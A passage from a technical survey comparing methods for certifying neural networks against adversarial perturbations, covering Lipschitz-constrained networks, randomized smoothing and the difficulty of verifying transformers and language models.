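| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch. One reason is that LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's convolutions need arithmetic on complex numbers. At radius 1, LipNeXt beats LiResNet by eight points of certified accuracy and 22 points of clean accuracy. At radius 36/255, its lead over BRONet shrinks from 3.6 points to half a point if BRONet also trains on synthetic images.

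Larger networks may improve these results further. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 raised it by only 0.6 points.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant still lowers accuracy. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on this constant, C. Certified accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and accuracy under attack (AutoAttack) at a larger radius of 0.5.

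| Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| C = 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| C = 16 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 |
| C = 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |
| PGD, no limit | 86.99 | – | 61.88 |

Multiplying every score by 10 would also multiply the margins and C by 10, so the certified radius would not change. The limit on C still matters because the cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the scores. When C is small, the network needs large margins relative to C to reach a low loss. At C = 128, it can fit the training data without them, and the certificate becomes almost useless even though a third of the images withstand the stronger attack.

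The PGD-trained network is more accurate than the network with C = 4, both on unaltered images and under attack. A user who does not need a proof therefore has good reason to prefer it.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the network predicts this class with probability p, which must be above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

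$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived this kind of bound in 2019. It works because the noise around an altered image overlaps heavily with the noise around the original. A shift of length δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most δ/σ, and the majority holds as long as the result stays positive.

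The method needs only the network's predictions, so it works with any architecture. But nobody can compute p exactly, and estimating it takes many forward passes. Even if all S samples agree, an allowed error probability of 0.001 gives a lower bound on p of only 0.001^(1/S). The largest certifiable radius is therefore 2.46σ with 1,000 samples, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. The first tenfold increase in computation raises this limit by 30%, and the second by 19%.

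For the example network, smoothing with 10,000 samples takes more computation than CROWN. But at width 10,000, CROWN needs 80,000 forward passes, while smoothing still needs 10,000. A graphics processor can also run many samples efficiently in parallel.

Smoothing is much less effective against changes to every pixel. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images grow. The last column of the table shows how much noise, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, would be needed to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 if all 10,000 samples were given the same class.

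| Images | Inputs (d) | ℓ∞ radius for an ℓ2 radius of 1 | σ needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9.1/255 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 3.8 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 3.8 would overwhelm an ImageNet picture. The conversion also applies to Lipschitz certificates. A LipNeXt certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1 for an image of this size does not cover changing every pixel by one brightness step.

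For ℓ2 changes, smoothing has been more accurate than Lipschitz constraints on ImageNet. The survey by Li and colleagues, covering results up to August 2022, lists a certified accuracy of 45% for smoothing at radius 1, twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached in 2026. However, smoothing certificates have a small probability of being false. Researchers also usually test smoothing on a small sample of the ImageNet validation images, often 1%, because it is slow.

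The number of forward passes can understate the difference in running time. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on networks that classify every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 street scene. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.17, their Lipschitz-constrained network certified 77.3% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an unconstrained network with 120 samples certified 84.8% but took 63 seconds. Smoothing used 120 times as many forward passes but took about 600 times as long, partly because it ran a statistical test for each pixel.

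With only 60 samples, smoothing certified 38.9%. Massena and colleagues also applied both methods to a single Lipschitz-constrained network, using smaller images of pets. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did. Of the two, only the Lipschitz certificate is practical for a system that has to respond within a fraction of a second.

### Small controllers

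Complete verification suits small networks that control machines, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition. These networks are also small enough to train with almost any bound.

A safety property of a controller usually covers a region of possible states, such as every position of another aircraft within a certain range. One proof holds for every input in that region, so the verifier has to run only once unless the network changes. The developer also needs to account for rounding in the deployed controller.

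Even with only two outputs, a controller that takes camera images is as hard to verify as an image classifier, because it has too many inputs for a verifier to split the input region.

### Image classifiers

For image classifiers, the choice depends first on whether users need a proof of robustness. If they don't, PGD training gives the best combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in most of the comparisons above. Single-step variants can reduce the computation required, provided that developers test the model with a stronger attack to check for collapse.

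If users need a proof against small ℓ∞ changes, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, combining attacks with intervals and then running a complete verifier certifies about 65% of images. Smoothing had reached 68.2% by 2022, according to Li and colleagues, but it has a small chance of error and needs many forward passes for every prediction. At 8/255, plain intervals do almost as well as the mixed methods, and SortNet, which limits a Lipschitz constant measured in the ℓ∞ norm, does better than both.

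On ImageNet, smoothing had a certified accuracy of 38.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, but at larger radii no method in the survey certified any images. For ℓ2 perturbations, Lipschitz-constrained networks are better when speed or a deterministic proof matters most, and smoothing is better when accuracy matters most.

### Many classes

CROWN-IBP and targeted attacks need more computation as the number of classes grows. This growth hardly affects interval bounds, Lipschitz certificates or smoothing, and loss fusion can keep linear bounds practical during training.

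More classes can make training harder. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained Lipschitz-constrained networks with a loss that penalised only the closest rival class for each image. During the first 100 epochs, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Pushing one rival away could let another move closer, so progress in one epoch might be lost in the next.

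The loss used to train LiResNet penalises all rival classes at once. For each rival, it adds the most that the correct class's margin over that rival could shrink within the target radius, or within the currently certified radius if that is smaller. This takes one number per class and no extra pass through the hidden layers. Together with LiResNet's new architecture, the loss produced the first nontrivial deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

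### Transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Their attention layers compute a score for each pair of tokens, turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, and use these weights to average the tokens' values. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so a certifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities as well as weighted sums.

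Attention also rules out the simplest Lipschitz certificates. Attention scores are products of two functions of the input, so the same small change can have a larger effect when the input values are larger, and no single constant bounds that effect for all inputs. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues tried versions of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, but none was competitive with LiResNet. LipNeXt reached two billion parameters by replacing attention with shifts.

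Computing linear bounds takes too much memory even for networks far smaller than a modern language model. If a model has 4,096 numbers per token and processes 1,000 tokens, one layer has 4.1 million values, and a full coefficient matrix between two layers would take 67 TB. The small windows that save memory in convolutional networks don't help here, because a token can depend on every token before it.

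To tighten the bound on the softmax step, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) bases transformer verification on exact optimisation of the softmax. This can take little computation when the tokens' values are fixed and each score has its own range. Raising a token's score increases the weighted average if its value is above the average and lowers it if its value is below, so the average is greatest when every score is at one end of its range. After sorting the values, a certifier needs to try only N + 1 combinations for N tokens, instead of 2ᴺ. In a real attention layer, however, the values vary too, and treating them separately from the scores loosens the bound.

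The networks in published tests are still small, like the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates about individual attention heads to BERT-tiny, a very small language model. With a ball of radius 0.002 around the input, the bounds for two heads reached their limits on all three properties tested, so they could not distinguish the heads. Replacing the ball with a set built from paraphrases of a sentence revealed a difference. The choice of perturbation set can therefore matter as much as the bounding method.

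A numerical ball also poorly describes what an attacker can do to text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 million variants that differ in one token and about 5 × 10¹⁵ that differ in two. Checking all the one-token variants takes 100 million forward passes, and checking all the two-token variants is infeasible. Restricting the attacker to a few synonyms, as in the sentiment test by Xu and colleagues, makes the problem much smaller but excludes most ways to rewrite a prompt.

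*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* explores whether intervals work better for models that read text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state forward. If one number in the state follows the rule $s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + x_t$, where |a| is less than 1 and each input can change by up to ε, the radius of the interval around s never exceeds ε/(1 − |a|), however long the text is. For a = 0.9, the limit is 10ε. Practical models have more complicated rules, so their intervals may still widen.

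For large language models, attacks and statistical tests are the practical options. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues guarantees about probabilities instead of worst cases. In the simplest such test, an evaluator who draws 10,000 prompts at random from a distribution and finds no failures can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.07%. The test takes one run of the model per prompt, whatever the model's architecture. But a model that fails on one prompt in a million would pass the test 99% of the time, and an attacker who searches for a failing prompt might still find one.
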